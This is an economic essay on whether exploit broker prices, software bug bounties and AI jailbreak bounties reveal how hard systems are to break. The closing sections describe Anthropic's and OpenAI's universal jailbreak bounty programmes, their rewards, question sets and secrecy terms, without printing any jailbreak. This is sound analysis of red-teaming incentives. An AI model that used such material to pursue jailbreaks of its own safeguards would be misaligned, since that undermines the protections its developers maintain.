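Zerodium's September 2019 price list is a good test of whether price tracks difficulty, because it reversed the usual order of iPhone and Android prices. In 2015, Bekrar had described Apple's iOS as the mobile system with the highest cost and complexity of attack. The 2019 list offered $2.5 million for the best Android attack and $2 million for the best iPhone attack. CERT-EU called it the first confirmed time that Android exploits were worth more.

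If prices measure difficulty, Android had become harder to break than the iPhone. CERT-EU reports that Google and Samsung were improving Android's security, which supports this reading. The memo also mentions that Android 10 had come out early that month and that possibly nobody had broken it yet. A new version can raise prices temporarily, because buyers may need to replace exploits that have stopped working.

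Bekrar gave a different explanation for the iPhone, saying that so many iOS exploits were available that the price of new ones was falling. That could happen even if iPhones had not become easier to break. Suppose a team spends $1 million on average to find an iPhone attack, and brokers pay $2 million for one. More teams will start looking, and eventually brokers will have more attacks than their customers want. The brokers then cut their offer to $1.5 million, although each attack still costs $1 million to find.

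Even so, most sellers in a glut probably expected to spend less than the price on offer. So if Bekrar was right, the earlier iPhone offers were well above what skilled teams needed to cover their costs, and anyone using them to measure difficulty would have overestimated it.

His account is open to doubt, however, because a buyer benefits when sellers believe their goods are plentiful, and CERT-EU gives no count of the exploits on offer for either system. The size of the iPhone cut is also uncertain. The memo puts it at $500,000, but that reduction may have applied only to attacks that needed the owner to tap something.

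By 2024 iPhone exploits again had the higher price, this time on Crowdfense's list. The two brokers had different customers and different stocks of exploits, so they may have needed different things. That explanation is at least as likely as the relative difficulty of the two systems having changed twice in ten years.

### Prices compared with labour

A more direct test is whether exploits sell for roughly what it costs to make them. For 159 exploits with known dates, Ablon and Bogart measured the time from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. Their records did not include the time spent finding each flaw, which developers told them averaged about a month.

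They used a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overheads, or $210,000 a year, which is about $805 per working day. Finding a flaw takes about 21 working days and writing the exploit about 16, so the labour costs roughly $29,900. This is a minimum, since it leaves out equipment and searches that found nothing.

Another figure from the same study allows a rough correction for the failures. One team said that each of its researchers delivered about four exploits a year. At $210,000 per researcher, that is $52,500 per exploit, including the time spent on unsuccessful searches and on flaws that customers didn't want. Most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000. Ordinary exploits in the mid-2010s therefore sold for roughly one to two times their labour cost, which suggests that competition kept prices fairly close to the cost of the work.

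This relationship holds for the general level of prices, but less clearly for price differences between products. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of an exploit, including the system it attacked, that predicted how long it took to develop. Yet a 2012 Forbes price chart listed Windows exploits at $60,000 to $120,000 and Mac exploits at $20,000 to $50,000. An obvious explanation is that Windows had more users. Difficulty could still explain some of the gap, though, because Ablon and Bogart's collection contained few Mac exploits, and flaws in one system may take longer to find even if they take no longer to exploit.

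Better defences did not always lengthen the work either. Before 2007, exploit developers in the RAND collection mostly attacked a part of a program's memory called the stack. Software makers then protected the stack, so the developers moved to another part, the heap, which was more complicated but had fewer protections. By 2010 the makers had protected the heap as well, but the time needed to develop an exploit had not changed. A company can block one way into its product without making the product harder to break into, if skilled attackers know another.

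The top phone offers are much further from these costs. At $210,000 a year, $7 million would pay for about 33 years of one researcher's work. If the team that CXOToday describes had five members who worked for two years, their labour would cost $2.1 million, or 30% of the offer. The rest would have to reflect upkeep, the risk of failure and the value of the exploit to its buyer. The RAND collection doesn't show how much each contributes, because it consists mostly of exploits for Windows and Linux computers. RAND did observe that the buyer often decides the price, however long the work took.

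### Phones and edge devices

The largest price gap on the 2026 lists is between phones and edge devices, the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the internet. TrendAI found that Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an attack on Cisco or Fortinet equipment and $50,000 for one on a home router. The price for an iPhone attack was 50 to 70 times the Cisco price. Zerodium also priced edge devices well below phones on its last known list, and Nvwa, a Chinese buying programme, priced them below personal computers on an archived list.

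TrendAI considers exploits for edge devices underpriced, given what attackers gain from them. A single compromised device can give immediate access to an organisation's network, and spies have used one exploit against hundreds of victims. If price depended only on usefulness, the gap should be much narrower.

Difficulty explains the gap better. If many people can break a firewall and few can break an iPhone, sellers of firewall exploits compete until the price approaches their costs, however useful the exploit is to the buyer. The gap is also several times larger than the differences due to sanctions, rival agencies or the special interest in Tor users. Of all the evidence on the brokers' lists, this comparison best supports the idea that prices contain information about difficulty.

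But part of the discount may come from buyers' alternatives. A spy who wants to enter a company's network can often use a stolen password or a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. TrendAI describes one case in which Ivanti, a maker of network equipment, released a fix in February 2025 and attackers began using the flaw about a month later. A spy with these options has little reason to pay for a zero-day, while someone who wants the private messages on one up-to-date iPhone has fewer options and will pay more.

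TrendAI also runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the makers, so it knows the market well but has an interest in drawing attention to the flaws it buys. At its Pwn2Own contests, researchers win prizes for breaking fully updated devices. A successful attack wins $150,000 to $250,000 on a phone and $3,000 to $25,000 on a home router. Crowdfense also pays more for phone attacks than for router attacks, but its phone offers are about 20 to 47 times the contest prizes for phones, while its router offer is only about 2 to 17 times the prizes for routers.

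A researcher has to break into the same phone whether a contest or a broker is paying. Both pay more for phones than for routers, so that order may well reflect difficulty. But the size of the gap depends heavily on who is paying and whether the flaw will stay secret, so we can't infer from Crowdfense's list that an iPhone is 50 times as hard to break as a firewall.

### Prices on a criminal market

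Criminals pay far less, mainly because they buy exploits for flaws that are already public. Luca Allodi of Eindhoven University of Technology spent about six months building a credible identity to join a Russian criminal forum, which he calls RuMarket. In *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation*, he examined the forum's trade from July 2010 to April 2017 and found 89 exploits for 57 flaws in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. All of the flaws were public before the exploits went on sale, typically for about three months.

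Individual exploits cost $150 to $8,000. When a seller bundled several exploits, Allodi divided the package price equally among them, so many of the figures are estimates. Customers could also rent exploit kits, web servers that try several exploits on each visitor, for $150 to $2,000.

Allodi examined what affected the prices of the 39 exploits that sellers offered without other services. Older exploits were cheaper, by an amount that depended on the software. In his most detailed model, an exploit for Oracle's Java lost about 1.4% of its price for every 1% increase in its age, while exploits for Microsoft and Adobe products lost almost nothing. Allodi suggests that old flaws in Microsoft and Adobe products remained useful for longer, which fits other research on how slowly people update their computers. Age and software maker together explained about 40% of the variation in price.

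He found no relationship between price and each flaw's standard severity score, but that score mainly reflects how much damage a flaw can do, so it wouldn't measure difficulty well. A separate rating of how complicated a flaw is to exploit would be more useful, but 55 of the 57 flaws were rated low or medium. With so little variation, the study cannot show whether criminals would pay more for exploits that are harder to write. It does show that prices can differ by a factor of 50 among exploits that are all fairly easy.

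The forum's rules also show how much an exploit's price depends on other people not having it. An administrator stopped one seller from charging $3,000 for an attack on Windows because the method was already public or soon would be. This didn't change how much work the seller had done, but the administrators would not let anyone charge for the attack.

Flash exploits allow a rough comparison with other markets. On RuMarket they cost about $570 on average. Ablon and Bogart heard that a Flash exploit could fetch $30,000 to $50,000 on the black market, which is close to what Hacking Team paid for its zero-days. A zero-day therefore cost roughly 50 to 90 times as much as an exploit for a known flaw. The developer of the cheaper exploit didn't have to discover the flaw, and the buyer could use it only on unpatched computers. Once a flaw is public, an exploit for it is both easier to develop and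 less valuable to buyers, so the comparison can't show how much of the price difference reflects difficulty.

### Cheaper discovery in 2026

If AI models make software flaws much cheaper to find, and exploit prices depend on difficulty, the top offers should fall. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that they haven't. He writes that asking an advanced model to look for a flaw costs pennies, yet brokers are offering up to $9 million for a phone attack, compared with $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019.

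Vlcek's explanation is about exclusivity. When everybody uses the same few models, they find the same flaws, and makers repair them within days, so nobody will pay much for them. Only flaws that ordinary use of these models does not uncover remain valuable, and they have plenty of buyers.

This may be right, but the prices don't establish it. The $7 million and $9 million offers were already on Crowdfense's 2024 list, so they cannot show how buyers reacted to models released in 2026. The iPhone offers that TrendAI recorded in early 2026 were also unchanged from 2024. This might mean phones are as hard to break as ever, or that Crowdfense hasn't revised its list. Vlcek also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because his company, AISLE, sells an AI system that it says finds flaws other tools miss.

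Comparing pennies with millions is also misleading, because the pennies buy one question to a model, while the millions are offered for a complete, reliable attack. If each attempt costs ten cents and one in a million produces a usable exploit, that exploit costs $100,000, plus the cost of an expert to sort real finds from false ones. Vlcek himself says that using models on a large scale can become very expensive, but he gives no figure for the cost of a finished exploit. The right number to compare with a broker's offer would be a developer's total spending, including failed runs, divided by the number of working exploits.

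The evidence that AI can find flaws is better than the evidence of what it costs to turn them into phone attacks. Ellis describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. Teams of leading security experts built the three winning systems. Ellis concludes that AI is making flaws in poorly defended software much cheaper to find, while experts who use it are extending their lead over everyone else on the best-defended products.

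If he is right, cheap exploits should lose value first, and prices for phone exploits could move in either direction. Attackers would spend less on each search, so they could accept lower prices. Defenders would use the same tools to remove flaws, making the remaining ones harder to find. Exploits would also stop working sooner, so buyers would pay less for them. A fall in Crowdfense's offers after 2026 might therefore mean that iPhones had become easier to break, or that Apple was fixing flaws faster.

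## Whether software bug bounty payouts track difficulty

A bug bounty is closer to what Schechter had in mind than a broker's offer is, because the reward doesn't have to cover years of secrecy and upkeep. But it measures difficulty only if the effort of finding flaws affects the reward the developer sets, or if researchers respond to the reward as the participation condition predicts.

### How developers set rewards

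Developers mostly set bounties by how much harm a flaw could do. For its websites and online services, Google sets a maximum reward for each kind of flaw in each class of product. Under the July 2024 table, a flaw that lets an outsider run code on Google's servers earns up to $101,010 in the most sensitive products and $1,337 to $5,000 in low-priority ones, although it may take just as long to find in either. Google's reviewers then adjust the sum. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) mentions adjustments for how easily an attacker could use the flaw and for the quality of the report, but none for the hours spent searching.

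A payout can also change when reviewers reassess a flaw's harm. Secuna, a bug bounty company, describes a flaw that seemed to expose full credit card numbers. Reviewers found that the numbers were partly hidden and cut the payout by about half, although the researcher had done the same work.

Payouts also depend on the developer's budget. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* recommends that a developer with two full-time engineers handling reports set rewards at roughly the cost of two engineers' time, since it gains nothing from flaws it cannot fix. A developer that followed this rule and hired a third engineer would raise its rewards even if its product were no harder to break. The essay also argues that developers should price flaws by how difficult they are to find, ignoring defences that only make an exploit harder to write.

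The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for open-source software, is an example of a budget lowering rewards. In 2026 it cut its reward for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257 and for a minor one from $597 to $68. Secuna reported the official reason as being that rewards depend on sponsors' contributions, while researchers blamed a flood of AI-generated reports. The programme later stopped taking submissions while it reconsidered.

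Developers sometimes adjust payouts in direct response to difficulty. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google lowered its payouts for Chrome and raised them for Android as AI tools spread, and that its Android programme now prioritises the kinds of flaw those tools struggle to find.

### Why researchers accept less than brokers pay

Secuna estimates that governments and brokers pay ten to a hundred times what developers pay. Part of the gap pays for extra work, since a developer needs only a reproducible flaw. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw every two weeks and earns a $10,000 bounty for each. Spending two months turning one flaw into a reliable exploit means giving up its bounty and about four others, so a broker must offer more than $50,000 for the exploit to pay better. The researcher must also keep the exploit working and wait months for the last instalment.

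Bounty programmes also offer legal safety. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on HackerOne. Nearly a quarter had not reported a flaw they had found because the company had no policy on reports and they feared legal trouble. Researchers also want credit, which can lead to jobs and consulting work. Participation rises sharply when companies start publishing the flaws reported to them.

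Many participants do not depend on the money. Most researchers on the platform work part time, 27% are full-time students, and the median bounty is $800. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* points out that someone who earns $5,000 for a few days' work on a personal challenge may be quite satisfied, but a person who sells exploits for a living must find good flaws consistently.

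### Elasticity

If researchers mostly search for credit or pleasure, raising the reward should bring few extra reports. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in the price. Suppose a developer doubles its reward from $1,000 to $2,000 and reports rise by 20%, from 50 to 60 a month. The elasticity is then 0.2. If reports had risen to 125 a month, it would be 1.5.

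If we assume for now that researchers care only about money, the two results support very different readings of a $2,000 payout. When the elasticity is 0.2, researchers would have submitted 50 of the 60 reports for $1,000, so five payouts in six are at least double what the finder required. When it is 1.5, 75 of the 125 reports come from people who required between $1,000 and $2,000, so most payouts are within a factor of two of the finder's expected cost.

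A low elasticity therefore makes payouts a poor measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show that flaws are easy to find. Researchers may be indifferent to money, or they may have already found most of the flaws that are cheap to find, leaving only ones that would cost far more than $2,000. The number of reports would be the same in both cases.

Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020 to estimate how the number of reports a programme receives each month changes with its average bounty. Accounting for the programme's age, the company's industry and several other factors, they estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and their estimates imply that doubling its bounty would bring about half a report more.

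Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much raising bounties increases the number of reports, because they could not account for how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws are rarer and earn more, so a month with two serious reports has a high average bounty and a low count, which makes generous rewards look ineffective. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe modest bounties are enough. HackerOne's programme managers thought newcomers cared least about the reward and the best researchers, who have other opportunities, cared more.

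### Google's reward increase

Google's July 2024 increase allowed a more direct test. Rewards in its main programme had barely changed since 2013, and the new table raised the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers. Their comparison group was two smaller Google programmes whose reward tables stayed the same. They ended the study period at the end of 2024 because rival companies raised their own rewards in 2025 and AI tools became common.

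After the reward increase, researchers reported about 13 more flaws a month, a rise of roughly 37%. Wang and colleagues estimated the elasticity at 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45), close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate. It is less certain that the reward caused the rise. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 also gave about 13 extra reports a month, but the interval ran from 2.5 fewer to 28.6 more. A sudden jump may be the wrong thing to look for, since a researcher who starts work in July may find nothing until October.

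The response was much larger for some valuable flaws. An earlier version of the paper reports results for "Tier 0" flaws, which affect Google's most sensitive products, and for "high merit" reports, which reviewers marked as exceptional. Tier 0 reports rose from one every three months to more than three a month, while their average payout rose from $7,417 to $16,626. High-merit reports rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. The elasticities were 7.2 for Tier 0 and 2.2 for high merit, with very wide intervals of 2.2 to 32 and 0.7 to 9. The latest version gives a high-merit elasticity of 1.34.

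Flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity had an elasticity of only about 0.25, so whether money brings in better flaws depends on what "better" means. The Tier 0 estimate also starts from only about six reports in 18 months, and Google redrew the categories in its table at the same time, which may have affected how reviewers classified flaws. High merit partly reflects the care that went into the report, so a researcher can respond to a larger reward by improving the report without finding a harder flaw.

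Even with these doubts, the Tier 0 result is a reason not to infer difficulty from a lack of reports. By June 2024, Google had received six reports in 18 months of flaws in its most sensitive products, which could have suggested that they were extremely hard to break. Researchers then reported about 20 such flaws in six months. The products probably had not suddenly become that much weaker. A better explanation is that capable people had been spending their time elsewhere because the old reward was too low to justify the effort.

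Wang and colleagues support this explanation by separating veterans, who had reported to Google before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans produced most of the increase in high-value flaws, which suggests they could have found such flaws earlier. Newcomers accounted for more of the overall increase. Their number did not rise noticeably, but a small group was unusually productive, and some may have moved from other companies' programmes.

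Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professional researchers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental ones, who come across a flaw while using Google's products. Incidental researchers need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward hardly affects them. Because they make up most of the participants, the total has a low elasticity. Professionals respond to the reward in the way Schechter's proposal requires. A payout for a difficult flaw is therefore better evidence of the cost of finding flaws than the programme's average payout.

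The result calls for caution for two other reasons. Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted researchers. Excluding cloud flaws, total reports no longer rise, but Tier 0 and high-merit reports still do. The study also had no data on how many flaws existed, and Google adds new code constantly. Tier 0 and high-merit reports seemed to decline later in 2025, which Wang and colleagues think may mean that the remaining flaws were harder to find.

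The average payout in the two comparison programmes rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although Google had not changed their reward tables. Reviewers were presumably paying for a different mix of flaws or awarding more bonuses. An average payout can therefore rise substantially even when the developer offers the same reward for any given flaw.

### Falling returns within a programme

If flaws become harder to find as people remove the easy ones, reports to a bug bounty programme should slow as it ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most received a burst of reports in the first weeks, then the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme receives about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as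 many in its hundredth.

Later flaws earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding them. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the rewards to a researcher who finds *k* flaws in one programme grow as *k*^1.40, while the chance of getting that far falls as *k*^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two:

*k*^1.40 × *k*^−1.85 = *k*^−0.45.

In a single programme, the payoff from the tenth flaw is about 35% of the payoff from the first. Searching across many programmes pays better, because the payoff then rises slightly with each find. Researchers therefore move to new programmes, and each launch reduced an existing programme's reports by about 1.2 that month.

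This movement makes it hard to say how much of the decline is due to difficulty. The cost to break depends on how many flaws researchers find per hour, and Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours worked. If half the researchers leave, reports may halve even though every remaining flaw is as easy to find as before. Twitter's programme received reports at an almost constant rate, so the decline was not universal.

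Later evidence on the same questions is mixed. With more data and better controls, Sridhar and Ng found no significant loss of reports to new programmes, but they did find that older programmes received fewer reports. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th, a large gap when the median is four. Sridhar's thesis, *Hacking for Good*, had reached the opposite conclusion on both points.

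If rewards in an old programme rise more slowly than the cost of finding flaws, its payouts will understate that cost, because researchers who would have needed more money have left and the payouts cover only flaws that somebody still found worth looking for. A developer could keep those researchers by raising the reward or by making their searches cheaper. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a study with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that funding better tools for finding flaws is a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of zero-days.

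### Rewards raised until someone claims them

Google has come close to running Schechter's scheme on two of its products. In February 2015 it offered $50,000 to anyone who could take lasting control of a Chromebook in guest mode through a web page. SecurityWeek reports that Google doubled the offer in March 2016 because nobody had claimed it. The amount was large and the programme was well known, having paid researchers more than $2 million for other flaws the year before (Google, 2016). In 2017 Google paid $100,000 to a researcher known as gzobqq for an attack of this kind.

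By Schechter's reasoning, the lowest expected cost for any searcher was above $50,000 and no more than $100,000. That range is narrower than most evidence about software provides, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Google changed the Chromebook's software continually, so the version broken in 2017 was not the one that had gone unbroken in 2015. The winner may also have been lucky, and a year without a claim is weak evidence of difficulty if only a handful of people tried.

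Android's bounty programme gives more evidence about who was searching. By early 2017 Google's top Android prize was $50,000, for a complete remote attack or a break into the phone's most protected parts. The programme began in 2015, and a Google spokesperson confirmed to VentureBeat that nobody had ever claimed its top prize. Skilled people were certainly taking part. Google (2017) reports that in the previous year it paid 115 people an average of $2,150 per reward, and that the most successful group, C0RE Team, earned over $300,000 for 118 reports.

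C0RE Team earned about $2,500 per report, so the top prize was worth about 20 ordinary reports. If the team was choosing the work that paid more for the effort, it must have expected a complete attack to take more effort than finding 20 ordinary flaws. This rough comparison of difficulty avoids many of the problems with exploit prices, because the same people were working on the same product for the same buyer.

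However, it does not rule out that someone had a complete attack and sold it to another buyer. In November 2015, the exploit broker Zerodium was advertising up to $100,000 for an Android attack, at least twice what Google offered at any time before June 2017. Google's silence about such sales is not evidence against them, because Zerodium's terms forbade sellers to tell the software's maker.

In June 2017 Google raised the top prize for Android exploits to $200,000 and the reward for a remote attack on the kernel, the core of the operating system, from $30,000 to $150,000. It said it did so because nobody had claimed the top prize in two years and each new version of Android had more protections. Two months later the security researcher Guang Gong reported an attack on Google's Pixel phone, for which Google paid $112,500, more than twice the old maximum. The old reward had probably been too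 low to attract the people who could do the work, though Gong may have begun before the increase.

Neither case shows precisely how much the attack cost to find. In Ozment's auction the reward grows a dollar at a time, so a claim comes soon after the reward passes somebody's cost. Google waited a year or more and then doubled or quadrupled the reward. If an attack costs $60,000 to find, a jump from $50,000 to $200,000 will attract a finder, but the claim shows only that the cost was between those two amounts.

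The later increases are even harder to interpret. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounties Continue to Rise as Google Boosts its Payouts* reports that Google raised the top Chromebook reward to $150,000, and VentureBeat reports that it raised the top Android reward to $1 million in 2019. By 2026 the Android maximum was $1.5 million, for an attack on the Pixel's security chip that needs no action from the owner and survives a restart. That attack is far more demanding than the one Google offered $50,000 for in early 2017, so the thirtyfold increase does not mean that Android has become thirty times as hard to break.

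### Comparisons over time and between firms

Payouts track difficulty best when the product, the rules and the pool of searchers stay roughly the same and only the reward changes. If a $50,000 reward attracts no claims and a $100,000 reward soon attracts one, the cost of finding a bug was probably between those amounts. A change in the number of reports at a constant reward can also indicate a change in difficulty, if the developer knows how many people are searching.

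The 2026 cuts to Chrome's payouts would make a good test of whether payouts track difficulty. If AI tools have made Chrome's flaws easier to find, researchers should keep reporting them for less money. If flaws are as hard to find as before and Google cut the rewards mainly to reduce the number of reports its staff must read, valid reports should fall along with the poor ones. The payout is lower in either case, so the number of valid reports after the cuts matters more than the payout.

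Comparisons between firms are much weaker. In Sridhar and Ng's model, the bounty, the company's revenue, industry and profile, and the programme's age together explained less than 4% of the variation in monthly reports. Allowing each programme its own baseline raised the share to 39%. So programmes differ in lasting ways that these factors do not capture, and the size of the code base open to searchers is an obvious candidate. A company that pays $5,000 per flaw may have stronger software than one that pays $1,000, or it may just have more code, a larger budget or a reputation for rejecting reports.

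Total payouts also don't isolate difficulty. Google (2025) reports paying just under $12 million to over 600 researchers in 2024, and Secuna reports that Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, or roughly $22,900 each. Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to mid-2026, or about $35,600 each. Microsoft's higher average could come from products in which bugs are harder to find, more generous rules or a few large awards, and the totals alone can't separate these causes.

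An industry may receive few reports for reasons other than difficulty. Sridhar and Ng estimated that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Banks may have better defences, which would make their flaws harder to find. But a flaw in a bank is also easier to turn into money, so a finder may prefer to sell it to criminals. The data fit both explanations, so the lower count isn't enough to conclude that banks are harder to break.

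## What the universal jailbreak bounties offer and ask for

Developers have paid for software flaws for much longer than they have paid for jailbreaks. In August 2024, Anthropic added a reward for universal jailbreaks to the small invitation-only bounty programme it already ran for its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that month that no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, which was a slight overstatement given Anthropic's existing programme.

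### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Participants, whom Anthropic chose from applicants, attacked a safeguard that customers did not yet have. Sharma and colleagues later explained that the payment for each report depended on how many of the ten questions the model had answered.

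The public challenge of February 2025 began without a prize. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who complained that the community was doing Anthropic's work for no reward. On Wednesday, two days after the launch, Anthropic announced the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes. It did not change the classifiers that week, so the reward for breaking the same system rose from nothing to a maximum of $20,000.

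In May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased classifier that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers from the 2024 programme and newcomers whom Anthropic accepted took part. Four days after that bounty closed, the company moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later campaign on the same model, with a top reward of $35,000 and payments that rose by 5% for each answer that earned a "strong pass".

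Anthropic now runs a standing programme. Under its March 2026 terms, the company offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They can disclose the programme and their membership in it, but need Anthropic's consent to reveal the questions or any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed the weakness.

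Anthropic also accepts reports on HackerOne of jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced no reward for these.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started a year later, with narrower rules. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The bounty offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts.

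OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both sums that September but also required that the prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, again offered $25,000 to the first finder. It cut the questions to five, dropped the prize for using several prompts, and applied only to the model inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the reward to $50,000.

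| Date | Developer and model | Top reward | What counts as universal | Who may enter | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15,000 | Detailed answers to ten questions | Invited applicants | Not announced |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000, first finder | One technique for eight questions | Anyone | Anthropic asked for responsible disclosure |
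| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Consistent success across many weapons topics | Invited applicants | Not announced |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | $25,000, first finder | One prompt for ten questions | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000, first finder | One prompt for ten questions, without setting off moderation | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
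| By January 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | $35,000 | Detailed answers to eight questions | Invited applicants | Not announced |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, latest model | $35,000 | Detailed answers to a secret set of biological questions | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000, first finder | One prompt for five questions, without setting off moderation | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
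| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | $50,000 | Defeat of OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |

Most of the other publicly announced reward money for jailbreaks comes from third parties. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the contest had $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading AI companies. 0DIN runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks of many developers' models.

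### How the terms change what a reward means

OpenAI offered $25,000 for each of three different tasks. As written, the GPT-5 task was harder than the ChatGPT agent task because it added the moderation rule. The GPT-5.5 task kept that rule but had half as many questions.

The shorter list helps a searcher less if a technique that succeeds on one question usually succeeds on the others. Suppose a searcher comes up with a promising technique every 20 hours, and each technique has an 80% chance of succeeding on each question, independently of the rest. Each technique then has an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten questions and a 33% chance of succeeding on all five. If the searcher's time costs $75 an hour, the expected cost of a universal jailbreak is about $14,000 with ten questions and $4,600 with five. The real difference is probably smaller, because a technique that succeeds on one question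 is likely to succeed on similar ones. OpenAI may also have chosen harder questions when it shortened the list.

The required level of detail matters as much as the number of questions. If Anthropic raised its threshold from half the detail of an unguarded model to three quarters, the $35,000 would be harder to earn. OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether its $50,000 bounty is harder or easier to earn than Anthropic's.

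OpenAI's 2025 rules also offered $25,000 for a single prompt and $10,000 for several. At $75 an hour, the larger prize covers 333 hours of work and the smaller covers 133, or about 13 hours per prompt if there are ten. The ratio between the prizes reflects how much more OpenAI wanted the reusable technique, and the company could have chosen it without knowing how long either kind takes to find.

Paying only the first finder makes a reward much less attractive, because each searcher's expected winnings may be too small to justify the preparation. Searchers may also keep searching after someone has won, unless OpenAI tells them.

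Anthropic's standing programme pays for each new jailbreak, so someone who comes second with a different technique can still be paid. Its $35,000 reward could therefore attract more people than a $50,000 prize that goes only to the first finder. OpenAI may have dropped its first-finder rule, since the July 2026 announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" without mentioning the rule.

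Partial awards have the opposite effect, making a programme worth more to searchers than its top reward suggests. Suppose someone finds a full jailbreak every 300 hours on average and a partial one worth $3,000 every 100 hours. With a top reward of $15,000, they can expect to earn $50 an hour from full jailbreaks and $30 from partial ones. The $80 total is enough for someone whose time costs $75 an hour, even though finding a full jailbreak costs them $22,500. Applying the participation condition to the $15,000 alone would underestimate that cost by a third.

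Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid out $95,000 in total for partial results, although nobody found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI gives partial awards only at its discretion, so participants cannot count on them.

Non-disclosure agreements probably raise the cash reward people require, because participants who sign them can't publish their findings and take credit. Credit is one reason people search for software flaws at a loss. Without that incentive, a paid jailbreak reward may be a better upper bound on the finder's cost than a paid software bounty.

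Other terms make the search cheaper for participants than for a criminal. Anthropic's participants use a free copy of the model and have permission to attack it. In the February challenge, an automated grader also showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the model's instructions in practice. A reward that covers a participant's costs may therefore be much less than a criminal would have to spend.

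### Severity and difficulty

Software developers mostly set bounties by how much harm a flaw could do, and jailbreak rewards may develop the same way. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks alongside its Fable 5 programme. The scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

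On the last of these, a technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. If Anthropic paid by this scale, a jailbreak would earn less for being hard to find. That would make sense for a company deciding what to fix first, since it should worry most about attacks that criminals are likely to have. But the payouts would be a poor measure of difficulty, and could even rank harder jailbreaks below easier ones.

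A jailbreak's score for going beyond existing tools can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating.

### The doubling to $50,000

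OpenAI gave no reason for the new amount it set in July 2026. The increase looks like Schechter's rising reward, in which a developer starts low and pays more until somebody makes a claim. If so, $25,000 was too little to pay for finding a universal jailbreak. Other plausible explanations include models that had become harder to break, successful attacks that had become more dangerous, and a need to attract more or better researchers.

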